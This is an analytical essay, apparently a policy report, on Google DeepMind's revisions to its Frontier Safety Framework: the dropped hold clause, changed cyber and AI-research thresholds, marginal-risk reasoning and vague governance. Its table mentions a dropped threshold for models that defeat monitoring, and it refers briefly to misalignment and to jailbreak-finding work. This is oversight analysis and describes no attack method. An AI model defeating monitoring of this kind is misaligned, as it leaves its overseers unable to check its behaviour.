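Google has made outright commitments in other documents. In July 2023, Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their most powerful new models tested before release by people inside and outside the company, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. They intended the commitments to last until regulation covering much the same ground came into force.

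The second set came at the AI summit in Seoul, four days after version 1.0 of the framework. According to METR, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and Google DeepMind was one of three that already had a detailed framework. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they would keep risks below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if, in the extreme case, they could not keep risks below those thresholds.

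An exploratory document can fulfil the promise to publish. Nothing in the Seoul text stops a company from describing its framework as early research, and the signatories expected their methods to change. Google updated its framework on 4 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit.

The commitment to set thresholds is harder to fulfil in this way. The Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds by capability, as Google does, but adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Google's misuse CCLs now depend on an estimate of "expected harm at severe scale", so almost nobody except Google can make that assessment. A CCL also marks the point where danger begins without safeguards, whereas the Seoul commitment concerns the point where the danger is intolerable even with safeguards in place. Google describes that second point only as "acceptable" risk.

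Google can fulfil its promise to hold back a model only through its conduct, and the later charge that it broke its commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro was about conduct. But the framework should at least not understate the promise, and it does. In Seoul, Google promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep within bounds. Nine months later, it wrote in version 2.0 that its response "may involve" a hold. A company can't release itself from a promise by describing it more vaguely elsewhere, but someone who read only the framework would underestimate what Google owes.

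Google's freedom to revise the framework is a further difficulty, because a company that has promised to stay below a threshold can keep its promise by raising the threshold. Revision is reasonable if new evidence shows that the old threshold was in the wrong place, but it defeats the threshold's purpose if the company revises because a model is about to cross it. Anthropic addresses this for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of safety goals it introduced with version 3.0 of its policy. It says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Version 3.1 of Google's framework has no equivalent sentence. Adding one would barely constrain Google if its revisions follow the evidence, as it says they do.

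### Honesty about uncertainty, and the price of withdrawn promises

Google's defenders can reply that tentative language is honest. *Google releases new AI safety framework* (Semafor, 2025) reports that Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel, explained why the framework had to change when version 2.0 came out. Safety tests and mitigations had to evolve because researchers had recently learned to make models much more capable by giving them more computing power while they answer, and because models were gaining tools and the ability to act on their own. The article adds the example of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have applied to models trained at a certain scale. DeepSeek's R1, a powerful Chinese model, would have escaped it because so much of its ability came from computation after training.

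This reply is strong when the promise depends on a particular measure. If Google had promised in May 2024 to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, it might have kept that promise and still missed a new source of danger. Anthropic's trouble with its own sixfold buffer also shows a problem with tying a promise to a particular measure.

Scientific uncertainty is a much weaker reason to avoid a commitment when the company controls what it promises. Anthropic now promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, record every change to the policy, and commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. It can do all of this however the science turns out. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it shifted its firm commitments from what it would do about a dangerous model to what it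 would disclose and to whom. That is a loss, but it shows that a developer facing the same uncertainties as Google can still make many commitments.

Tentative plans can also be specific. Anthropic calls its roadmap goals public goals, not hard commitments, and grades itself on them. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards that would match all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It gave a target date of 1 January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success, since this was a research problem. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October. Google's 2024 aim to implement its framework by early 2025 was the same type of stated intention. A framework presented as research can include dates, confidence levels and public grading, but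 Google's current framework has little of any of them.

The other reply is that companies do harm when they make promises and later withdraw them. After Anthropic's rewrite, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. If that view spreads, one company's withdrawn promise makes other companies' promises less useful, including the ones those companies intend to keep. By this argument, it was better for Google to promise little in its framework and disappoint nobody.

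This has some merit, since a false sense of security is worse than none, but the comparison leaves out how much the public learned from the withdrawal. Anthropic had to publish its reasons, newspapers covered the change, and critics could quote the old text against the new. Google reduced its sentence about putting models on hold to a possibility in February 2025 and removed it that September. The "Past Updates and Changes" section of version 3.0 gives only the numbers and dates of earlier versions. Google had never called the sentence a commitment, so it had very little to explain when it took the sentence out.

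## What has been revised since 2024, and who decides

Google has rewritten the framework three times since May 2024, each time on its own authority. The change to the sentence about putting models on hold was one of about twenty substantial changes. Roughly as many tightened the rules as weakened them, but Google explained most of the changes that tightened the rules and almost none of those that weakened them.

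### The revision rule

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind promised to review the framework periodically and publish "substantive revisions as appropriate", but gave no timetable. In version 3.0, it wrote that the framework "will be updated at least once a year", and sooner if there were reasonable grounds to think that the framework had become inadequate or that Google was not following it.

Each year, Google's staff assess whether the framework still suits the risks and whether Google has followed it. They judge its suitability using evaluation results, new research, information from industry forums and the company's compliance record. Google "may" then change the risk domains, thresholds, tests or mitigations.

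In version 3.1, Google DeepMind replaced "updated" with "reviewed", so it can now complete the exercise without changing anything. This is sensible, because a duty to update every year would force unnecessary edits. But a review, unlike an update, may leave no public trace. Google does not promise to publish either assessment, so outsiders might not learn the results of the next one, due by April 2027.

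In the last step of a revision, "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version and the assessment behind it. Google does not say that they must approve it, although they can presumably send it back. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind listed its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples of these bodies. It also assigned the AGI Safety Council to check periodically how the company was implementing the framework. Version 3.0 removed all three names. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI team member, criticizes the current governance section for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Readers also can't tell who could stop Google from weakening a threshold in a revision.

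Google DeepMind can revise the framework without any outsider's consent, though some laws now require developers to publish revisions. When it announced version 2.0, it wrote that choosing the right thresholds and mitigations would "require the input of broader society, including governments", but the revision rule it wrote seven months later has no step for collecting that input. Google DeepMind also decided internally which dangers to cover. It wrote in its report on Gemini 3 Pro that it had concentrated on the domains its "internal experts" judged least remote.

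The independence of Google's safety staff therefore matters a lot. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that moving the responsibility team closer to the company's lobbying and policy work prompted internal concerns that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. These concerns are hard to assess because nobody outside Google knows how much say the team has over the framework. Version 3.1 came out before the move, so the next revision will be the first that Google writes under the new arrangement.

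### What has changed

The table lists the main changes. "Tighter" means a change requires Google to do more or act sooner, and "looser" means the opposite. The last column shows whether Google gave a reason in the framework or in an announcement.

| What changed | How | Version | Direction | Reason given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on development or deployment | From "would" (or extra protocols) to "may", then no clause | 2.0, 3.0 | Looser | No |
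| Testing interval | From every 6x in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning to "regularly", then to before a new model's first external release | 2.0, 3.0 | Looser | No |
| Autonomy domain | Google dropped it | 2.0 | Looser | Yes |
| Threshold for helping experts make new biological weapons | Google dropped it | 2.0 | Looser | No |
| Limit on incidents, fixed before release | Google dropped it | 2.0 | Looser | No |
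| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Google added them to biological weapons | 2.0 | Tighter | Yes, in version 1.0 |
| Security levels | Google matched one to each misuse and ML R&D threshold | 2.0 | Tighter | Yes |
| Safety case before release | From one option among several to a rule for every misuse CCL | 2.0 | Tighter | Yes |
| Dependence on rivals | Google dropped the warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on theirs | 3.0 | Tighter | No |
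| Releases that need a safety case review | From general release to all external releases, and to large-scale internal use at the ML R&D CCLs | 3.0 | Tighter | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Google added the domain | 3.0 | Tighter | Yes |
| Approval of response plans | Google dropped the rule that governance bodies approve them | 3.0 | Looser | No |
| Threshold for automating attacks on poorly defended organisations | Google dropped it | 3.0 | Looser | Only in general terms |
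| Threshold for help with major cyber attacks | From a tenfold cost cut to expected harm on a severe scale | 3.0 | Unclear | Only in general terms |
| Threshold for speeding up AI research | From 3X to 2x, then no figure | 2.0, 3.0 | Unclear | Only in general terms |
| Tracked Capability Levels | Google added two | 3.1 | Tighter | Yes |
| Security for misuse CCLs | From level 2 to level 2+ | 3.1 | Tighter | Yes |
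| Conditions for accepting a model | Google deleted "for example" | 3.1 | Tighter | No |
| Retesting of later versions | New condition, but no end date | 3.1 | Unclear | No |
| Threshold for a model that defeats monitoring | Google dropped it | 3.1 | Looser | No |
| Yearly revision | From "updated" to "reviewed" | 3.1 | Looser | No |

By this count, nine changes are tighter, nine are looser and three are unclear. Splitting or merging rows differently would shift the totals a little, and the rows aren't equally important. The count doesn't support the view that Google has steadily weakened or steadily tightened its framework. More than half of the looser changes came in version 2.0, in which Google also first tied security levels and safety cases to its thresholds.

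Google explained seven of the nine tighter changes but gave a specific reason for only one of the nine looser ones, dropping the autonomy domain. It pointed to the new misalignment section and wrote that its threat models showed no need for extra deployment safeguards against people misusing autonomous models. Companies naturally advertise their improvements, so the pattern does not prove that Google had bad reasons for the other looser changes, but it leaves outsiders with the least information about the changes they would most want to examine.

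Several of the changes that tightened the framework need qualification. The security recommendations, for example, became more specific but also lower. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind set out a scale of measures whose lowest step above ordinary industry practice roughly matched level 3 on RAND's scale, and whose top step roughly matched level 5. In version 2.0, it recommended level 2 for the CBRN and cyber thresholds and nothing higher than level 4. The comparison is rough because Google DeepMind had not assigned the original steps to particular thresholds, and because it cited a RAND working paper in the first version but the finished report in the second.

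Level 2+ makes up part of that difference and, according to the GovAI analysis, is especially valuable now that AI companies are more worried about insider threats. Strangely, the CBRN entry in version 3.1 keeps Google's old argument for a low security level, that the likely attackers are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of what RAND calls OC3 groups, meaning criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 2+ is supposed to stop broadly these same groups.

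The safety case rule became broader and less exact. Under version 1.0's second deployment level, Google would have set a target for keeping incidents "below a prespecified amount" and released the model only after testers had shown that the safeguards met it. Version 2.0 extended this process to every misuse CCL, which Google said all deserved it. It also dropped the target, so a governance body now judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The wider coverage is an improvement, but dropping the target is a loss, because a target that staff choose before they see the results is harder to bend than a judgement they make afterwards.

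Version 3.0 introduced a list of conditions under which Google would accept a model that had reached a CCL, and put the words "if, for example" in front of it. Read literally, the conditions were only examples, and Google could have accepted a model on other grounds. Version 3.1 made a small but useful change by deleting "for example".

The change log does not disclose this deletion. Rijo describes three of the six logged changes as editorial, including the one that Google records as "more detail on our risk management process". That is a fair reading of the log, but the detail includes new rules. Version 3.0 required Google to reassess a later version of a model whenever its abilities had materially improved. Version 3.1 requires this only if Google also believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. But Google removed a provision that ended these reassessments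 once it had deployed a more capable model, so the rule now continues to cover older models that it keeps improving. Whether the new rules are stricter overall depends on how often each provision would have made a difference.

### The hold clause

The hold clause was the only sentence in the framework about stopping work on a model. It covered both deployment and development, which the framework has handled differently since Google removed the clause.

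Little is missing for deployment, because a model at a CCL still needs internal approval before any external release, so it is in effect held until approved. Google also holds models back in practice. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public and gave access only to a restricted group. No clause about holds required this, and Google had the power to do it without one.

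Under the old clause, Google might also have paused development while it improved a model's security. Since version 3.0, the acceptance conditions have included a note that Google requires deployment mitigations only for certain releases and uses, "not further development". The security condition has no such note, so on a careful reading, Google should not consider a model at a CCL acceptable for further development unless its weights are adequately protected. This requirement may be left over from the old clause, but Google doesn't say what happens if security falls short, and it can meet the condition by judging its existing protection adequate.

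Google also changed when the conditions apply. Under version 1.0, it would have acted when a model reached the evaluation thresholds, which it designed to be triggered well before a CCL. The current conditions apply once a model has reached a CCL or TCL. Reaching an alert threshold still leads to a response plan, but since version 3.0 no governance body has had to approve the plan, which no longer lists a hold as an option.

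### From 3X to 2x to "substantially"

Google has defined the threshold for speeding up AI research in three ways:

| Version | What the model has to do | Example figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | It "could" significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory if deployed widely | 3X | The existing pace of algorithmic progress |
| 2.0 | It "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially | 2x | AI progress in 2020–2024 |
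| 3.0 and 3.1 | It "has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially | None | "Historical rates" |

Suppose AI has raised the pace of progress to 2.2 times the old rate. The model then reaches the threshold in version 2.0, which is 2 times, but not the one in version 1.0, which is 3 times. Under the two later versions, the answer depends on whether Google considers 2.2 times substantial.

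The 3X in version 1.0 and the 2x in version 2.0 measure different things. The first refers to algorithmic progress, or better methods, while the second refers to AI progress as a whole, which also depends on how much computing power developers use. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, with computing power and algorithms each contributing a factor of three. If AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress, three years of better methods fit into one, for a gain of 27 (3 × 3 × 3). Computing power still grows threefold, so the total gain is 81, which equals two normal years (9 × 9). On these assumptions, 3X in algorithms and 2x overall are the same threshold, so Google did not tighten it by changing the number.

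With equal contributions from computing power and algorithms, the overall pace is simply the average of the two. The model in the example then gets a different answer depending on what runs at 2.2 times the old rate:

| What runs at 2.2 times the old rate | Algorithmic pace | Overall pace | Reaches 3X (version 1.0)? | Reaches 2x (version 2.0)? | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress overall | 3.4 | 2.2 | Yes | Yes | Google decides |
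| Algorithmic progress only | 2.2 | 1.6 | No | No | Google decides |

The equal split is an assumption. If algorithms contributed a third of normal progress, tripling their pace would raise the overall pace to about 1.7 times, and the 2x threshold would be the harder one to reach. Google also offered both figures as examples, so it could have treated a smaller acceleration as enough. But under the first two versions, a reader who knew Google's measurements could have done this arithmetic. Flynn and colleagues wrote that they had "sharpened" the definitions of the CCLs in version 3.0, which is an odd description of a revision that removed both the 2x figure here and the tenfold cost reduction from the cyber threshold.

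The baseline matters as much as the multiplier. In version 2.0, Google fixed it at the rates of 2020–2024. The phrase "historical rates" gives no dates, so the baseline could rise as AI speeds up research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress ran at 1.0 a year from 2020 to 2024, 1.4 in 2025 and 1.8 in 2026, and now runs at 2.2. The current rate is 2.2 times the 2020–2024 rate, about 1.9 times the 2020–2026 average, and about 1.2 times the 2026 rate. If Google used the most recent year as its baseline, research could speed up greatly over a decade without any single model reaching the threshold.

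The change from "could" to "has been used" delays the response. Suppose Google finishes a model in January, and tests show that it could double the pace of research. Staff begin to use it widely in March, and by September Google finds that progress has doubled. Under version 1.0 ("could") and version 2.0 ("can"), the model reaches the threshold in January, even if Google never deploys it. Under the current version, it reaches the threshold in September at the earliest, and only if Google attributes the acceleration to the model and not to new staff or extra computing power. For those eight months, neither the recommendation of level 3 security nor the requirement for a safety case before high-risk internal use applies.

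Google can reasonably argue that a record of what happened is much better evidence than a prediction about how much a model would speed up a whole laboratory, which is very uncertain. It can also set its alert threshold so that preparations start before the acceleration shows up in the records. But thieves would want the weights in January, when the security would be most useful. Google kept the word "can" in the automation threshold, so it evidently doesn't regard predictions about research ability as useless.

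These definitions now affect real models. The first finding on ML R&D in Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon is that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration". The second is that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. Under version 2.0, a reader could have asked whether the first finding meant less than 2x, but the current framework has no number to compare it with.

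### Whether the revisions are learning

Google presents its revisions as the result of growing knowledge, but it may instead change a rule when a model is about to make that rule inconvenient. Either explanation would produce the same new text, so deciding between them requires other evidence.

The direction of the changes is a weak test of whether Google is learning from new evidence. If a threshold is Google's honest best estimate of where danger starts, new evidence should be about as likely to lower it as to raise it. If Google could foresee raising it later, it should have set it higher already. On that view, nine tighter changes and nine looser ones look fairly healthy. But Google wrote in version 2.0 that it had deliberately set its thresholds on the cautious side. Cautious thresholds should tend to rise as uncertainty falls, so a run of looser ones would also be consistent with learning.

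The timing of a revision is more informative, though it can mislead. The redefinition of the cyber threshold is the most suspicious case. Earlier in 2025, Google had reported that the cyber abilities of Gemini 2.5 had grown enough to call for a response plan. In September, it replaced the threshold's tenfold cost reduction with "additional expected harm at severe scale". A sceptic would conclude that Google moved the threshold because a model was approaching it. However, Google also changed the baseline for measuring a model's help from the AI tools of 2024 to a world without generative AI, which makes any given model look more dangerous. It also rewrote the CBRN threshold in the same terms, which suggests a general redesign. And developers often learn the most about a threshold when a model approaches it, because they can then find out whether high test scores go with a real ability to do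 harm.

Google could check whether revising a threshold changed the result for its latest model by scoring the model under both the old and the new wording. If the model would have reached the old threshold but does not reach the new one, Google should justify the change with reasons that would be just as convincing if no model were awaiting release. This would take little extra work because the testing is already complete by then, but the framework does not provide for it.

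If Google had written in May 2024 what result would lead it to abandon the sixfold testing interval, and had later reported that result, there would be little reason to doubt its motive. For instance, it might have promised to replace the interval if its forecasts of when models would pass the tests were badly wrong for two models in a row. Anthropic published something close to this when it reported that it could not establish its own sixfold buffer with confidence. Google may have had the same difficulty, which would be a good reason to drop the interval, but it has never given that or any other reason.

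Anthropic also keeps a public archive of the goals it has completed or meaningfully changed. The entry for its goal on finding jailbreaks gives the original wording and the outcome, including the period from April to September over which Anthropic compared its automated system with outside participants. Readers can see that Anthropic retired the goal because it believed it had met it, and they can challenge the comparison. Google DeepMind keeps all four versions of its framework online, so readers can find out what changed, but it gives few reasons for the changes.

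Changes to alert thresholds are even harder to follow. Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, if a model crossed an alert threshold but was still far from the CCL, Google's response plan might add further assessments. Under version 3.1, the plan may instead include moving the threshold. This can be sound practice, since alerts that come too early waste effort and teach people to ignore them. But it also lets Google change a threshold because a model reached it. The framework does not contain the alert thresholds, so Google can move one without publishing a new version or adding a line to the change log.

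Some revisions pass these tests fairly easily. Level 2+ makes Google's own recommendation more demanding, which a company looking for convenience would not have chosen. The new tracked levels pass for the same reason, as does the removal of the warning that Google's adoption of its protocols might depend on its rivals. The autonomy domain passes only partly, because Google gave a reason based on its threat models but did not publish the analysis.

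The removal of the hold clause is the hardest revision to explain as a result of research. A better understanding of biology or hacking could show that a threshold is in the wrong place, but not that a company should keep developing a model whose safeguards aren't ready. Google might have learned that holds do little good when competitors carry on, as Anthropic argued when it withdrew its own promise, but that would be a judgement about competition. Google may instead have considered the clause redundant once every release needed approval, but that would explain removing only the half about deployment.

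## Where the text leaves decisions to Google's judgement

Since Google removed the hold clause, the framework prevents the release of a dangerous model only if Google's own reviewers find that the model fails a condition. The protection this gives depends on how tightly the text limits those reviewers' judgement. For a model near the cyber CCL, version 3.1 leaves at least eight decisions to Google and gives a firm test for almost none of them.

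### One model, clause by clause

Suppose Google has fully assessed a model, found it below the cyber CCL and released it. Further training then produces a version that is noticeably better at finding software flaws.

Google has to decide whether a new version's gain in capability is "material", because staff repeat the full assessment only for a material gain that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The glossary defines a material capability increase partly as a material increase in performance, which is circular. Its only example is a version that reaches a critical capability level (CCL) the previous one had not. But the full assessment is meant to establish whether a version has reached a CCL, so staff have to guess the result before deciding whether to run it. The general benchmarks they check first could easily miss a narrow gain in hacking, and the shortened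 early warning evaluations are optional.

Google can skip the full assessment when it gives a new version to a few outside partners early, provided the release is "low-risk", which Google DeepMind defines as small, private and restricted to particular groups or organisations. The definition sets no maximum number of users, so it could cover fifty security researchers or several thousand developers at one bank. Reviewers must still find the risk acceptable even if the model has reached the CCL, but without a full assessment they have to base that judgement mostly on who the partners are.

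If staff run the full assessment and the model crosses the alert threshold, Google involves outside experts "as needed", then decides whether the model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 2.0 gave examples of high-impact attacks, such as disrupting the key systems of well-defended organisations, but version 3.1 gives none.

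Google has no figure for how much harm counts as severe, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle whether a risk is severe. If every expert agreed that the model would raise the number of successful attacks on power companies from two a year to three, at an average cost of $2 billion each, the additional expected harm would be $2 billion a year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes definitions from two other companies. xAI's threshold was more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, so this harm would qualify. It would fall far short of OpenAI's, which was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

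If Google finds that the model has reached the CCL, it must judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The assessment "could" take into account the factors Google lists, such as the scale of the release, but Google doesn't have to consider any of them, and none has a stated weight. According to the glossary, the CCLs determine which levels of residual risk are acceptable. This can't be right as written, because a CCL describes a model without safeguards, and residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

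Google can accept a model before the security team has finished the level 2+ measures that protect its weights from insiders, if it judges the existing protection adequate. It may also lower the recommended level if public models with similar abilities have weaker security.

Google can satisfy the same security condition by deciding that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google does not say whose benefits count or who weighs them. The condition on residual risk still applies, and it should be very hard for an open release to meet, because Google warns that people with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. The most likely argument for publishing a model at the cyber CCL would be that similar models are already public.

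All of this goes to "the appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify. If Google finds that a model at a CCL poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it also aims to share information with government authorities where that would help. A model whose risk Google has accepted would hardly ever meet that description, so under this clause governments would mostly hear about models that Google had held back or misjudged.

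The first decision, whether the gain is material, gets the least scrutiny but can remove the need for most of the others. If staff find that the gain is not material, nobody has to consider the CCL, the residual risk or the security level.

### Weaker rivals as a reason to release

Under the marginal-risk clause, Google may count the weak safeguards on similarly capable public models in favour of releasing its own model, on the grounds that the added risk "is likely low". Under version 3.1, Google also judges safeguards by the increase in the likelihood of harm "from the proposed external deployment", a phrase absent from version 3.0.

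The reasoning is sound for a single decision, because Google prevents very little harm by withholding its model if a criminal can get the same help from a rival's. It becomes a problem when several companies reason this way in turn.

Suppose four companies, each with somewhat weaker safeguards than the one before it, refuse any release that would add more than 10 units of expected harm a year. Attackers use whichever public model helps them most, so the total harm is whatever the least protected model allows.

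| Release | Harm if it were the only model | Harm already possible | Harm added | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 9 | 0 | 9 | Approve |
| Company B | 18 | 9 | 9 | Approve |
| Company C | 27 | 18 | 9 | Approve |
| Company D | 36 | 27 | 9 | Approve |
| Company A again, with safeguards as weak as D's | 36 | 36 | 0 | Approve |

Companies B and C can now weaken their safeguards in the same way. Without breaking the rule, each of the four companies then offers a model that would cause 36 units of harm on its own, more than three times what any of them would have approved if it had been alone in the market. Companies also have ordinary reasons to loosen safeguards, which cost money and turn away legitimate users such as security researchers.

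The example depends on attackers treating the models as interchangeable. If some attackers can use only one company's model, or get more done by combining several, each release adds more than 9 units, and a careful reviewer might refuse earlier.

A small change to Google's rule would stop this sequence. In its longer explanation of the clause, Google gives the example of a rival whose safeguards are less effective than its own. If Google made that a requirement, a company in B's position could not release a model with weaker safeguards than A's. OpenAI already requires its safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's when it relaxes its rules in response to a rival. The requirement would not help much, though, if a fifth company ignored all limits and published an unprotected model at 36 units, because the others could then weaken their safeguards almost to that level.

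A ceiling on total harm would deal with both cases, and Google could measure that harm against the world without generative AI, the baseline it already uses for the misuse CCLs. On that measure, company B's model causes 18 units of harm and fails. The drawback is that B would have to withhold its model, or pay for better safeguards, to prevent only 9 units of harm. A company could reasonably resent this, so such a ceiling works best when a regulator applies it to everyone.

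Other companies have clauses of this kind, and Google's is milder than some. Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario, so a rival's equivalent model could keep Meta's from reaching the threshold. Google's CCLs use a fixed baseline, so a rival's model can't keep Google's from reaching one and affects only what Google does afterwards.

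Under version 2.0, Google could lower the recommended security level if similar models were widely available and had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since Google DeepMind published version 3.0, it has been enough for similar public models to have weaker security, whether or not they have been shown to cause harm.

### Dependence on other companies

Version 2.0 warned that Google's adoption of the protocols "may depend" on other organisations. Read literally, this let Google set aside any part of the framework because of what its rivals did. Since dropping the warning in version 3.0, Google has written only that some mitigations are most effective when the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption would protect society only if others provide similar protection. These statements are about how well mitigations work, and do not permit Google to do less.

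Still, Google says its security recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them. It recommends level 4 security for a model that could automate AI research but adds that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must take this on. This leaves unclear whether Google would adopt level 4 alone. Rivals' conduct also still counts in the judgements about marginal risk and adequate security, so the general condition is gone but several specific ones remain.

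Protection depends more on everyone taking part in some situations than in others. If five companies hold equally capable models and one guards its weights badly, thieves will go there, and Google's extra security achieves little. But Google's security matters a great deal, whatever its rivals do, if its model is well ahead, because thieves will want that one. The first company to automate AI research would be that far ahead, so the argument that the whole field must act is weakest for the threshold where Google makes it most firmly. The marginal-risk clause also gives little help to a company with the best model, since there is no similarly capable public model to compare it with.

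### Why fixed triggers misfire

One alternative to this judgement is a fixed trigger, such as a test score above which a company may not release a model, but most developers have avoided relying on one. METR quotes Microsoft's framework, in which the company defends qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the science is young.

In an invented example, 10 out of 200 models have reached the cyber CCL. A test catches 9 of them but also goes off for 38 of the other 190, so about four in five of its 47 alarms are false. A company that withheld every model that set off the test would hold back 38 harmless ones, some of which would have helped defenders find and repair flaws, and would release the one dangerous model that the test missed. Because dangerous models are rare in this example, even a fairly good test produces mostly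 false alarms. Google's use of alert thresholds is sensible here, since an alarm only leads to closer study and experts can raise an alarm that the tests missed.

Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum's concern that static thresholds could also put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

They also describe how xAI included fixed numerical capability thresholds in a draft framework, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with cyber abilities above them, and left the thresholds out of the final framework that August. The thresholds may have been wrong, as a defender of discretion would say, or inconvenient, as a sceptic would say. Outsiders can debate this only because xAI had published them.

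There are therefore good reasons to let reviewers judge whether a model is dangerous, but these are weaker reasons to leave the reviewers unobserved. People who sort 47 alarms for a company that loses money on every delay will probably err more often towards release than against it, and only a record of their decisions would reveal that pattern.

### Judgement that needs no further science

Most of the eight decisions contain one part that depends on uncertain evidence and another that Google could settle today.

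| Decision | What calls for judgement | What Google could settle now |
|---|---|---|
| Is the gain material? | Whether higher scores mean more help for attackers | Score gains that always lead to a full assessment |
| Is the release low-risk? | Whether partners might misuse the model or leak access | A maximum number of users |
| Has the model reached the CCL? | How much harm the model would add | What counts as severe, in deaths or money |
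| Is the residual risk acceptable? | How often attackers would get past the safeguards | A limit on incidents, fixed before release |
| Is weaker security adequate? | Which thieves are likely to try | A duty to publish each exception |
| Do the benefits of open release outweigh the risks? | How people would use the weights | Whose benefits count, and by how much they must exceed the risks |
| Who decides? | Nothing | The body, its members and who can block a release |
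| Should Google tell a government? | How serious the danger is | A deadline for telling it |

Defining "severe" belongs in the last column because it is a choice about values. xAI and OpenAI picked monetary figures that differ by at least a factor of a hundred, and no experiment could show which is correct.

The clearest example is that Google does not specify who makes the decisions. In the three-sentence governance section of version 3.1, Google states that it has a "well-established and comprehensive" internal structure, clearly allocated responsibilities at all levels, and legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. If that is accurate, Google already knows who decides and could publish the answer. The framework also omits the launch review forum that Google describes in its 2026 report on responsible AI.

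A GovAI team member, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this section "thin" but considers the new version a meaningful improvement overall. The post also complains that Google does not say when it would involve outside experts, what role they would have or what information they would get, whereas Anthropic has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

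Names would go out of date whenever Google reorganises, as it did in August 2026, but updating one takes a single line. Named reviewers might come under pressure, which is a reason to name an office instead of a person. Other companies publish such names. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, lists the four offices represented on its governance board. OpenAI identifies the group that advises its leadership and the board committee that can review decisions, and it says that the board itself may reverse them.

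### What outside raters have found

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave lower marks for "may" than for "will". Google DeepMind's version 3.0 scored 20%, slightly above the median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%.

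Google's scores varied widely around its average. It did well on matching security levels to thresholds (75%) and was the only company to cover all four risk domains the raters looked for. It scored 11% on governance, ahead of only Magic and Cohere. Version 3.1 would probably not do much better there, because its new governance section still doesn't name anyone. It might score higher on misalignment, which had no acceptance criteria in version 3.0.

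These marks are for the text, so a company with careful practices but vague documents would score badly. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came second on governance.

The gap between good and typical practice supports the distinction between the two kinds of discretion. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve companies had on each criterion. It would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, against a median of 17%. They suggest that companies haven't adopted the good governance practices available to them, while good methods for risk analysis may not exist yet. They also conclude that current frameworks may work better as "tools for internal iteration" than as a means of holding companies to account, which is close to how Google has always described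 its own framework.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies on a wider range of conduct. It gave Google DeepMind an overall grade of C- (1.76) in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), C (2.08) that December in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), and C (2.01) in July 2026 in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The July 2026 index ranked Google DeepMind third of nine companies, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

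The Future of Life Institute's grade for Google DeepMind's safety framework fell from C+ in December 2025 to C in July 2026. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, almost seven weeks after version 3.1 came out, so the fall is hard to reconcile with the GovAI author's view that the new version was better, though the raters may have been reacting to older changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers accused Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta of weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- over the same months, although it had withdrawn the best-known promise of the four. The institute also remarked that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority", which is the one gap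 in Google's text that would take almost no effort to close.

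## How Google used its judgement on Gemini models

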